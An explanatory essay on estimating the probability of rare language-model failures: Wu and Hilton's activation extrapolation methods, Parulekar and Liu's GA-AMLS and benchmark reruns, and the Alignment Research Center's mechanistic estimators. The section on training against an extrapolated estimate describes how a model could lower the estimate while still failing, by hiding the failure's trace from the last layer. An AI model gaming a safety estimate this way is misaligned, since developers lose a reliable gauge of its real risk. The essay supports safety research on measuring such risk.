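Treating each bit of a SHA-256 hash as a coin toss gives an estimate of the failure probability without a failing prompt or any samples. This is a presumption of independence, which treats the bits as unrelated because nobody has found any structure linking them. It also assumes that D is varied. If D contained only 1,000 prompts, almost certainly none of their hashes would begin with 60 zeros, and the true probability would be zero.

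Wu and Hilton developed activation extrapolation for trained language models in cases like this one, where search fails. They built two versions for their usual test, in which the model fails if its next token is a target token t.

### Fitting a bell curve to the logits

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), looks at one number per prompt: the logit of t minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs t when this margin is above zero. GLD computes the margin's mean μ and standard deviation σ over a sample from D, assumes that the margin follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and calculates how much of the curve lies above zero:

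R̂(D) = Pr[N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0].

If the margin averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated failure probability is 10⁻⁹. This estimate can be made even if no prompt in the sample comes close to failing.

Wu and Hilton say that far fewer than 65,536 samples are enough to measure μ and σ accurately. The difficulty is the shape of the tail. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks much like a bell curve near the middle, but its heavier tails would put the probability in this example at 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 19,000 times the bell curve's estimate. Hilton said in his talk that a bell curve fitted to the bulk of the team's logits described their tails badly.

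The version of GLD that Wu and Hilton tested has four adjustable constants, which they set using target tokens whose probabilities they already knew. Even with this help, GLD did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

### Recombining activations

The second version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), recombines parts of the sampled activations instead of replacing them with a curve. It has six steps.

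1. Draw n prompts from D, run the model on each, and record the vector v of activations just before the model converts them into logits. In the models that Wu and Hilton used, v has 512 numbers.
2. Whiten the vectors with u = A⁻¹(v − m). Here m is the average of the sampled vectors, and A is a matrix chosen so that AAᵀ equals their covariance matrix. The coordinates of u have mean zero and variance one, and no two of them are correlated.
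3. Choose a direction d, a vector of length one. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output t.
4. Split each u into a part along d and a remainder: a = (d · u)d and b = u − a. Because of the whitening, these two parts are uncorrelated.
5. Combine the a from every prompt with the b from every prompt, which gives n² synthetic activations.
6. Report the share of them that make the model output t:

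R̂(D) = (number of pairs (i, j) for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives t) / n².

Step 3 finds a failing activation without requiring a failing prompt. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary vector and uses the model's output weights to adjust it until t has the highest logit. It then shrinks the vector and repeats. The resulting activation may not correspond to any prompt.

A small example shows what recombination adds. Suppose that a and b can each be summarised in one number, that the model fails when they add up to at least 5, and that four prompts give the pairs (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). None of the four fails. Among the 16 combinations, however, the first prompt's a and the second prompt's b add up to 6, so QLD estimates the failure probability at 1/16. (The split here is chosen for simplicity and not by step 3.)

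With 65,536 prompts, there are 4.3 billion combinations, but the algorithm does not check them one by one. For each b, the values of a that produce t form a single interval. The algorithm sorts the a's once and looks up how many fall in each interval, so nearly all the compute goes to running the model n times. The same runs work for every target token, whereas importance sampling needs new runs for each.

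### How rare a failure the sample can reveal

With n prompts, the smallest non-zero estimate is 1/n for naive sampling and 1/n² for QLD. For 65,536 prompts, that is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for naive sampling and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for QLD.

The 4.3 billion combinations carry less information than 4.3 billion separate prompts would, because each a and each b appears in 65,536 of them. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and requires both an a and a b from the most extreme 0.003 per cent, the sample will contain on average about two such a's and two such b's. QLD returns zero if either kind is missing, which happens in about one run in four.

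The probability that a hash begins with 60 zeros is about 10⁻¹⁸, so QLD could not estimate it with this budget even if its assumptions held. Splitting the activations into more than two parts would produce more combinations (n³ for three parts), but each extra split adds another independence assumption.

The gain from n² combinations also depends on how the two parts share responsibility for the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a and b as independent draws from a standard bell curve and a model that fails when

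αa + √(1 − α²) · b > 10.

The failure probability p is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ whatever the value of α, which sets only how much each part contributes. Among n draws, the largest a is about √(2 ln n), and so is the largest b. QLD can pair the two even if they come from different prompts. It therefore starts to give positive estimates when

(α + √(1 − α²)) · √(2 ln n) ≈ 10.

Since p is roughly e^(−10²/2), the number of samples needed is about

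n ≈ p^(−1/(α + √(1 − α²))²).

The table applies this formula to Wu and Hilton's three cases.

| Contribution of the two parts | Model fails when | Samples needed | Samples needed if p = 10⁻⁹ | Rarest failure detectable with 65,536 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | a > 10 | p⁻¹ | 1 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Uneven split | a + 2b > 10√5 | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Even split | a + b > 10√2 | p^(−1/2) | 32,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

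When a alone decides the outcome, recombination achieves nothing, because every a was already in the original sample.

An even split is hard to arrange. In these models a has one dimension and b has 511, so d has to matter far more than a typical direction. But d can also matter too much. If the model outputs t whenever t's logit exceeds that of one particular token, the boundary between failing and passing activations is flat. Wu and Hilton chose d to point along the shortest vector that reaches the boundary, which in this case is perpendicular to it. Changing b then only moves an activation parallel to the boundary, so b has no effect and QLD does no better than naive sampling. With this choice of d, recombination therefore helps only when t's logit has to exceed those of several different tokens.

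### Uncorrelated parts that still depend on each other

More samples can make up for an uneven split, but they cannot correct a false assumption of independence. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more than 65,536 samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of importance sampling. They conclude that a poor independence assumption limits the method.

This happens with the four prompts in the earlier example. Their a's and b's are uncorrelated but far from independent, because one of the two is always zero. If D produces only those four prompts, the true failure probability is zero, so QLD's estimate of 1/16 is too high. QLD's estimate is too low when some common cause makes a and b large together, because QLD pairs most large a's with ordinary b's.

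Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates, and that the overestimates are worst for the rarest events. They point out that a few activations in language models take extreme values and that this pattern can remain after whitening. They also fixed an error in the published code for finding d, and the fix made QLD more accurate but did not remove the bias. An overestimate is the safer error for someone deciding whether to release a model, but it is less useful in training, where the penalty would fall partly on combinations that never occur.

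Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies the staged search described in the previous section to activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the whitened activations and starts with 2,000 sampled activations. In each round, it keeps the 40 per cent that come closest to producing t, copies them to return to 2,000, and varies the copies with a random walk that follows the fitted distribution. If the activations reach the failure region after 23 rounds, the estimate is 0.4²³, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Using many rounds can therefore produce estimates far below 1/n².

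The estimate depends heavily on the tail that the researchers assume. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS on 12 target tokens, with prompts made of random hexadecimal characters. When they assumed a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Their default tail, which is heavier, produced only one estimate that low, and a still heavier tail produced none. The choice of tail made little difference on two other prompt distributions. The check was small, with one run per token, but the differences on the hexadecimal prompts are too large to be noise.

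A developer can't settle the question by inspecting ordinary draws from D, because few of them lie in the tail. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and used the same settings for much rarer ones. Their default distribution, which a developer can replace, also treats the whitened coordinates as independent, an assumption much like QLD's. Both methods can also produce activations that no prompt would cause.

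### What the sample from D has to contain

GLD and QLD need only prompts sampled from D, so D affects the estimate only through the activations on those prompts. If two models have the same output weights and the same final activations on every sampled prompt, GLD and QLD give them the same estimate, even if one of them fails on a prompt outside the sample. The methods can therefore detect a failure only if its causes already show in the activations on ordinary prompts from D.

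Some failures do leave such traces. Suppose a model fails when two features are active together, and each is independently active on one prompt in 1,000. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁶. A sample of 65,536 prompts contains each feature about 66 times but probably never contains both at once. If one feature appears in a and the other in b, QLD forms about 66 × 66, or 4,300, failing combinations out of 4.3 billion, which gives the correct probability of 10⁻⁶.

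Suppose that the failure depends on a single feature, active on one prompt in 100 million. The sample almost certainly contains no such prompt. No a or b then reflects the feature, so no combination of them does either, and the sampled margins give GLD the same mean and standard deviation as if the feature did not exist. Extrapolation has no advantage over naive sampling here. The developer would have to give the feature more mass under D, but making it common enough to appear in the sample would also make the failure common enough to appear there.

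When a failure has several parts, D only has to produce each part often enough, not all of them together. Hilton's randomised articles from 2032 are an example. If each of three details is convincing in 2 per cent of articles, a sample of 65,536 contains about 1,300 articles in which a given detail is convincing, about 26 in which a given pair is, and probably none in which all three are. QLD could combine a pair from one article with the third detail from another.

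This works only if evidence of each detail reaches the last layer. An earlier layer might combine the three checks and pass on a signal only if all three succeed. An article with two convincing details would then produce the same final activations as one with none. Hilton said he hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

David Matolcsi's essay *Low Probability Estimation* raises another difficulty. Suppose a model misbehaves on prompts that are simultaneously extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in only 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind messages may also write untrue ones. If one in ten of the extremely untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.5 million times higher.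 This correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it.

According to Matolcsi, the Center holds that an estimator has to find only the correlations that the model itself represents. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but doubts that a model represents how often users will trigger its odd failures, and so expects such estimators to be of little help in predicting failures on real traffic.

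If a developer builds D from independent random choices, as Hilton does with the details in his articles, the prompts have no unknown correlations of this kind, but the model can create new ones. Wu and Hilton drew every token in their prompts independently, and QLD's assumption still failed, so the dependence must have come from the way the model processes the tokens.

Both of Wu and Hilton's methods also require a failure that is visible in a single set of logits. A catastrophe would more likely involve a long reply or a series of actions, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a simple filter could block a single dangerous token. In Matolcsi's example, a chatbot receives ten random words and writes at least 100 words in response, and the task is to estimate the probability that the response ends with a particular threat. A great many different stories could lead to that ending,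 and Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible.

### Training against an extrapolated estimate

These methods are attractive for a rare-output penalty mainly because they can give a training signal when nobody has a failing prompt. Wu and Hilton are therefore more interested in activation extrapolation than in importance sampling, even though importance sampling was more accurate in their tests. GLD's estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so gradient descent can lower it directly. QLD's estimate is a count, which usually stays the same when the model changes slightly. A developer would need a smoother version, such as one that gives partial credit to combinations close to the boundary.

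In the earlier example, the model fails when two features are active together. The penalty would act on the roughly 66 sampled prompts that contain the first feature and the 66 that contain the second. Training could weaken either feature's effect on the logit of t, and the model would then stop failing on prompts that contain both, even though no such prompt appeared in training.

The model could also lower the estimate without failing less often. Suppose training moves the step that combines the two features to an earlier layer, which passes on a signal only when both are active. The 132 prompts with one feature then leave no trace in the last layer, so QLD's estimate drops to zero. The model still fails on one prompt in a million, but a penalty on R̂(D) rewards this change as much as a real repair.

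GLD can give a misleading estimate even more easily. Suppose that the margin has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary prompts, and that the model also fails on a separate group of prompts with total probability 10⁻⁸. If training reduces the standard deviation on ordinary prompts to 1.5, zero goes from six to eight standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate falls from 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The true failure probability stays at about 10⁻⁸ because the model still fails on the separate group.

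Before training, any errors in the fit's assumptions may be accidental. Training the model to lower the estimate favors parameters for which those assumptions underestimate the risk. Matolcsi accepts that lowering an estimate can be useful even if it is not a realistic probability, and thinks experiments with tools much simpler than the Center's could be worthwhile. But Matolcsi also warns that the estimate must remain a reliable sign of danger throughout training.

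The ordinary loss might limit the gaming, since moving or narrowing activations could make the model worse at its main task. But a rare failure barely affects that loss, so hiding the failure may raise the loss no more than removing it would. A developer could also check the trained model with an estimator not used in training, such as importance sampling. This would expose a failure that no longer showed in the last layer but could still occur, if the search could find it.

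Latent adversarial training also does not need a failing prompt. It searches for changes to the activations that cause bad outputs and trains the model to resist them, but it does not estimate how often such activations occur.

Wu and Hilton proposed training against an extrapolated estimate but did not try it. Parulekar and Liu call GA-AMLS "diagnostic rather than defensive" and report no training run either. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a language model trained this way would fail less often or only get a lower estimate. Researchers could test this directly on Wu and Hilton's small models by running them 4.3 billion times and counting the failures. If training cut a failure's true probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, the count would fall from about 4,300 to about 43, which is still enough to compare with the estimate.

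## How eight prompt distributions changed the results

Wu and Hilton made such counts for the models before any penalty, because they needed true probabilities to score their estimators against. They ran three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on 2³² random prompts from each of eight distributions. On average, importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, but which of its two versions did better depended on D. In a later rerun, importance sampling's lead depended on how the researchers scored the estimates.

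### Eight kinds of random prompt

| Name | What the prompts contain |
|---|---|
| hex | Hexadecimal characters |
| camel | CamelCase tokens from Python code |
| colon | Python tokens, ending in a colon |
| if | Python tokens with a fixed "if" |
| caps | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | English words |
| spanish | Spanish tokens |
| icl | A repeated pattern, "A for …, R for …", with a random word for each letter |

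The last distribution's name stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In all eight distributions, each token is drawn independently of the others.

Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and finalised them before trying the last four. They still tuned the importance sampling temperature for each distribution, so the last four test the design of the methods but not how well one fixed temperature works across distributions.

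For each distribution and model, they picked 256 random target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the hexadecimal prompts, only 159 tokens fell in that range with the two-layer model and 135 with the four-layer model. In his talk, Hilton gave "tree" as an example of a target, so the "catastrophe" is that "tree" becomes the model's most likely next token. Each distribution has its own targets, so a difference in scores between two distributions may come from the targets as well as the prompts.

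The measured probabilities are uncertain for the rarest targets. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² runs, so Parulekar and Liu calculate a standard error of 48 per cent. At 10⁻⁷, the error is about 5 per cent. In the four-layer model, 22 per cent of the targets appeared fewer than 20 times.

Each method could make about 2¹⁶ model calls, but their computing times differed. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) recombines parts of stored activations. Once these are stored, it needs roughly 10 to 100 times less computing time per target than the methods that search for prompts.

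### From an estimate to a score

Write R for a target's true probability and R̂ for the estimate. The score is the Itakura–Saito loss,

R/R̂ − ln(R/R̂) − 1.

An exact estimate scores 0, and lower is better. If R is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ scores 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while an estimate of 10⁻⁶ scores 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. An estimate that is ten times too low is penalized almost five times as much as one that is ten times too high. The score depends only on the ratio of R to the estimate, so the same tenfold error gets the same score whether R is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. With ordinary squared error, the most common targets would almost entirely determine the result.

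(The Alignment Research Center's summary of the experiment prints the ratio the other way up, which would make overestimates the costlier mistake. The form above is the one Parulekar and Liu give. It also has the property that someone unsure of R does best, on average, by reporting the mean of the values they consider possible.)

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton put every estimate x through a correction before scoring it:

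x ↦ a · xᶜ + b.

They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimize the loss. To limit overfitting, they scored each target with constants fitted to the others. The constant b turns zeros into a small positive number, while a and c remove consistent errors, so a method whose estimates were always exactly 100 times too high would get a perfect score. The corrected score therefore measures how well the estimates would predict the true probabilities after being calibrated on similar targets whose true probabilities were known.

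Naive sampling returns zero for nearly every target, so after the correction it amounts to guessing b each time. The "constant" row in the table below gives the score of the best constant guess. The other rows give the four-layer averages for QLD, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), and the two importance samplers. GLD fits a bell curve to the logits. Of the two samplers, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each token position separately, and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) walks through whole prompts.

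| Method | Average loss, four layers | Typical factor above the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.62 | 14 |
| GLD | 2.48 | 12 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 7 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 4 |

The last column gives e raised to the loss, which is roughly the typical factor by which a corrected estimate exceeds the truth. This is because the correction can multiply all of a method's estimates by the same number, and the best multiplier makes the average of R/R̂ equal to 1, which reduces the loss to the average of ln(R̂/R). The corrected estimates tend to be too high because underestimates add more to the loss than overestimates do.

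Even the best method is therefore typically wrong by a factor of about four after the correction. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error on the logarithms of the probabilities and reached the same qualitative conclusions.

### Where the two importance samplers change places

MHIS had the best average, but whether it beat ITGIS depended on the distribution. With the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on the in-context learning prompts and ITGIS scored 2.30, which correspond to typical errors of a factor of 1.7 and 10. On the Spanish tokens, ITGIS scored 1.66 and MHIS scored 2.19, not far below the 2.62 that a constant guess averages. Neither distribution was used to develop the methods.

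Wu and Hilton use interactions between tokens to explain the advantage of MHIS on larger models. Such interactions might also explain the scores on the two distributions. Perhaps the model has to combine several letters and words to continue the "A for …" pattern, while Spanish tokens mostly affect the target logit one at a time. This fits the scores but remains an inference, because the experiment did not measure how strongly tokens interact on either distribution.

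A rerun by Parulekar and Liu, with the same models and distributions but a different loss, gives a partial check. In their symmetric scores:

- MHIS does better at all three sizes on hex and colon.
- ITGIS does better at all three sizes on camel and spanish.
- On if, caps, english and icl, ITGIS does better with one and two layers and MHIS with four.

Model size could explain the results on the four distributions in the last group. On the other four, the same method performs best at every model size, so something about the prompts or their targets must matter too.

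The switch is sharpest on the in-context learning prompts. With two layers, the loss is 26 for ITGIS and 97 for MHIS. With four layers, it is 940 for ITGIS and 39 for MHIS. A deeper model may make more use of the pattern, which would hurt ITGIS because it treats positions separately. But the temperature could also be responsible. Parulekar and Liu reused the values that Wu and Hilton had tuned on more common tokens, and those values may work poorly for rare ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could approximate each target logit by a sum of single-token effects and check whether the approximation is worse on the distributions where MHIS has the lower loss.

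### The ranking without the correction

Parulekar and Liu object that the correction relies on true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a real failure. Their own loss is finite even when the estimate is zero, so they can score the raw estimates. In the symmetric version of this loss, an estimate ten times too high or too low has a loss of about 3. An estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵, because missing a more common failure is a larger relative error on this scale.

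The table gives their results for the four-layer model. The last column is their own method, GA-AMLS, which searches among activations in stages.

| Distribution | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 309 | 1,520 | 46 | 134 |
| camel | 1,167 | 561 | 91 | 13 |
| colon | 152 | 768 | 34 | 11 |
| if | 119 | 615 | 34 | 6 |
| caps | 206 | 610 | 57 | 17 |
| english | 306 | 328 | 19 | 22 |
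| spanish | 744 | 312 | 66 | 7 |
| icl | 39 | 940 | 29 | 10 |
| Average | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

The order of the two families is now reversed. QLD beats both importance samplers on every distribution, and only MHIS on the in-context learning prompts comes close. Part of the change comes from the repaired QLD code and from the new loss, which weighs errors differently. But much of it arises because importance sampling often finds no failing prompt for the rarest targets and so estimates zero. The correction had been replacing those zeros with a sensible guess.

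Both rankings can be right because they apply to different situations. A developer with many known failures of a similar kind could use them to calibrate the estimates, and might prefer importance sampling. Someone facing a single unprecedented failure has nothing to calibrate on, so the raw scores are the relevant ones. QLD's raw scores are poor too. Its loss of 19 on English words is what a method would get if every estimate were about 130 times too high, and its loss of 91 on CamelCase tokens corresponds to a factor of more than 2,000.

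A single distribution can also dominate an average. With two layers, GA-AMLS and QLD are nearly tied, with averages of 51 and 54, but without the hexadecimal prompts the averages are 19 and 52. Parulekar and Liu also use a version of their loss that penalizes underestimates much more heavily, and QLD has the lowest average on that version at every model size. Its four-layer average is 857, but the hexadecimal prompts account for 98 per cent of that, and the other seven distributions average about 15. I.i.d. hexadecimal strings are probably the least realistic prompts in the set, so a developer has little reason to let them determine which estimator to use.

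Which method did better also depended on the target's rarity. For targets that appeared at least 2,000 times in the 2³² runs (a probability above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷), QLD had a lower symmetric loss than GA-AMLS with two and four layers. GA-AMLS did better in every rarer band.

More runs would not help much. Parulekar and Liu repeated both activation methods five times on 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the error. Getting the same answer after rerunning one of these methods is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is right.

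### Incoherent prompts and one-token failures

Drawing tokens independently almost never produces ordinary text. Suppose that at each of 25 positions, one draw in 20 would continue the text sensibly. Then only one prompt in 3 × 10³² would be coherent, and 2³² draws would almost certainly include none. The true probabilities in this experiment therefore describe how the models respond to jumbled words and code, and contain practically no information about conversations. The in-context learning prompts come closest to something a person might type, but only because most of their structure is fixed.

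Hilton described these distributions as a simple first thing to try, without much richness. They also suited the importance samplers, because ITGIS is defined only for independent tokens and independence makes the proposals in MHIS easy to sample from. With dependent prompts, GLD and QLD could run unchanged, but the importance samplers would need to be adapted somewhat, and it is unclear from the present scores whether they would keep their lead.

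The failures are just as simplified. Each is a single token chosen at temperature zero, so the same prompt always gives the same result. The Alignment Research Center points out that the formal definition also allows for more complex failures. For example, researchers could measure how often a model writes buggy code by giving its output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and counting a failure whenever the answer ends in "YES". But QLD and GLD, as tested, could not estimate the probability of such a failure because they need a condition on a single set of logits.

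Work from 2026 has moved to longer outputs, and in some cases to larger models, mostly by holding the prompt fixed. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of full-length harmful replies. To control the importance weights, one of their techniques draws the first part of a reply from the less safe copy of the model and the rest from the original. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the sampling scheme as under the original model, so later tokens don't change the weight. Dorman and colleagues also study whole texts that continue a fixed opening. These experiments show that rare-event estimation can work on more realistic outputs, but they cannot show how the results depend on D. Parulekar and Liu kept the random prompts, independent tokens, single-token failures and small models, and they list realistic prompt distributions and multi-step failures as future work.

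Wu and Hilton also did not train any model against their estimates, and a good score does not guarantee that an estimator would work as a penalty. The benchmark compares many targets in one fixed model, whereas a penalty has to track the same failure across successive versions of a model and fall when that failure becomes rarer. The correction does not help with this. If importance sampling finds no failing prompt, the constant b turns the zero into a plausible probability and improves the score, but its gradient is zero, so it cannot guide training.

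## Estimators that read the probability from the weights

Every estimator in Wu and Hilton's comparison runs the model on sampled prompts. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability without samples. Its approach starts from a mathematical description of D, such as a mean and a covariance matrix, and uses the model's weights to calculate how each layer changes that description. The description of the last layer then gives the failure probability. This estimate is called mechanistic because it is deduced from the network's structure. Like an extrapolated estimate, it can be above zero even when nobody has found a failing input. For neural networks, the approach has so far beaten sampling only when the weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve.

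### Carrying a bell curve through a neuron

Covariance propagation models the activations in each layer as a multivariate Gaussian with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Alignment Research Center treats the failure detector as extra layers at the end of the model, so the last number is the detector's output. Each layer involves two steps.

1. The layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The mean becomes Wμ and the covariance becomes WΣWᵀ, both exactly.
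2. The layer applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result no longer follows a bell curve. The method calculates its mean and covariance as if the input did, and continues with a new bell curve that has this mean and covariance.

Take a single neuron that computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and applies ReLU. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, z has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, ReLU gives an output with

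mean a = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

mean square b = (μ² + σ²) · Φ(μ/σ) + μσ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. Here a is 0.399 and b is 0.5. The output's variance is b − a² = 0.341, and its standard deviation is 0.584.

Covariances between neurons need a further approximation. Suppose a second neuron also has mean 0 and variance 1 before ReLU, and its covariance with the first is 0.1. After ReLU, the covariance is about 0.1 · Φ(0) · Φ(0) = 0.025. This is the first term of an infinite series that gives the exact covariance. The method drops the later terms because the next one adds only 0.0008.

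Suppose the model fails when the first neuron's output exceeds 3. This happens when z exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. The fitted bell curve puts 3 at about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean and gives a probability of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 320 times too low. The estimate is too low because ReLU cuts off the left tail, leaving a distribution with a long right tail that the bell curve doesn't fit.

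This error shrinks in a wide network, because each neuron in the next layer adds up many outputs, and sums of many independent quantities are close to Gaussian. Suppose a neuron adds 256 independent outputs like this one with equal weights, and the model fails when the sum is more than five standard deviations above its mean. The Gaussian estimate of the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The correct value is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is now only about five times too low.

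### Adding higher cumulants

Cumulants are a sequence of statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

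Cumulant propagation carries all cumulants up to some maximum order K through the network, and covariance propagation is the case K = 2. With K = 3, the estimated probability of exceeding a threshold gains the term

[κ₃/(6σ³)] · (t² − 1) · φ(t),

where κ₃ is the third cumulant and t is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the threshold. For the sum of 256 outputs, κ₃/σ³ is 0.103 and t is 5. The term adds 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, which brings the estimate to 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, within a factor of two of the correct value.

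Higher-order cumulants take more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many of these are duplicates.

The Alignment Research Center has also considered describing activations as a sum of features that switch on independently. An algorithm would choose each layer's features by calculation, so it could in principle include features that never appear in a sample. But the obvious measure of fit is an average over D, which favours features that explain typical behaviour. A feature that tracks how lethal an action is might be useless for explaining typical behaviour but essential for estimating the probability of catastrophe. The Center calls finding a better measure one of the major open questions for this approach.

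### Moving the input distribution towards failure

When D is a Gaussian, a developer can also optimise its mean and covariance. The Alignment Research Center suggests choosing the values that maximise the estimated failure probability, then training the model to lower the probability under that distribution. This is the two-sided scheme from the section on red teams, except that a formula replaces the attacker.

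This example uses the earlier neuron, z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and assumes that the model fails when z exceeds 6. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution.

| Input distribution | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Failure probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Mean moved to (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
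| Both standard deviations doubled | 0 | 2 | 0.001 | 1.6 |
| Mean moved to (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 |

A sample of 65,536 inputs from the original distribution would almost certainly contain no failures, but the formula still gives the optimiser a direction to move in. As with any optimised D, the optimiser also needs a limit, such as a penalty on divergence.

The formula is exact for one neuron, but in a deep network the optimiser maximises an approximation. It may therefore find a Gaussian for which the approximation overestimates the probability of failure, instead of one on which the model often fails. Language models add another difficulty because they convert each token into a vector, and a Gaussian over those vectors puts nearly all its probability on vectors that match no token.

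### What a layer's description leaves out

The Alignment Research Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly because the description of a layer does not record how the network computed that layer. The Center's example uses a function h that returns 1 on half of all inputs, in a pattern too complicated for the estimator to analyse. The first layer turns the input x into the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result matches the first layer's value.

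The two layers' answers always agree because both are h(x), so the true probability of a 1 is 1. But after the first layer, the description represents h(x) as a coin toss unrelated to x. It represents the second layer's answer as another unrelated coin toss, so the estimate is 1/2.

Such errors multiply when a model repeats several computations, as with the consistency checks described earlier. An estimator would have to detect that the two layers do the same computation to avoid these errors, which requires modelling all the layers together.

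### Activations that no input could produce

Modelling the layers together raises a different problem, because only some combinations of activations can occur. In the example, the two values of h(x) are always equal. If the description assigns probability to impossible combinations, a model that checks its own consistency will sometimes appear to fail those checks, and the estimate can be wrong by any amount.

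If the description instead allows only combinations that some input produces, it corresponds to a distribution over real inputs, and the estimate is the exact failure probability under that distribution. The drawback is that the estimate can be above zero only if a failing input exists.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which confining a method to possible activations is too strict. A function on N possible inputs has a 50 per cent chance of returning 0 everywhere and a 50 per cent chance of returning 1 on exactly one input, and no feasible computation can tell which. A reasonable estimate of how often it returns 1 is 1/(2N). Such a method could give a positive answer only by establishing that an input returning 1 exists, so it would generally have to answer zero. A search for failing prompts has the same limitation.

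The suggested solution is to drop the requirement that the description be a real probability distribution. An estimator could keep a list of moments (averages of products of activations) that may be inconsistent with one another, as long as nobody has found an inconsistency. Cumulant propagation uses such a list, but it still works layer by layer, so it can still lose the link between two copies of h(x).

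### Matching random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around a measurable standard, the matching sampling principle. The principle is the conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, if the estimator is given a short explanation of the network's structure.

Let θ be the network's parameters and π the explanation, which may be about as long as θ. The network M takes a context c and a random input x, and the estimator G has to estimate the average output over x. The principle requires

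E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

in roughly the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network. The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have with 1/ε² runs. The context prevents a trick. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply state it, but a short explanation cannot list the answers for every context.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition here, but the Alignment Research Center explains it with an example. An estimator starts with a justified estimate of zero for a network's average output, then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the network's structure links the inputs it checked to the others. If the network does always output 1, the Center expects there to be a short explanation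 of why.

The explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A stronger version of the conjecture is that for any training procedure, a parallel procedure can build the explanation as the network trains, using a similar amount of compute. Training and explaining the network would then take about twice the compute of training alone.

Matching sampling is a weak standard for rare failures. With 65,536 runs and a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, sampling has a typical error of 4 × 10⁻⁷, about 40 times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 10⁻⁸ and would meet the standard. The case for using the principle on rare failures therefore depends on the Alignment Research Center's expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

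### Results on wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested cumulant propagation on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate weight matrices with an activation function, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton on language models.) They chose the weights at random and then fixed them, so each estimate is for one particular network. They estimated the average of each output over independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

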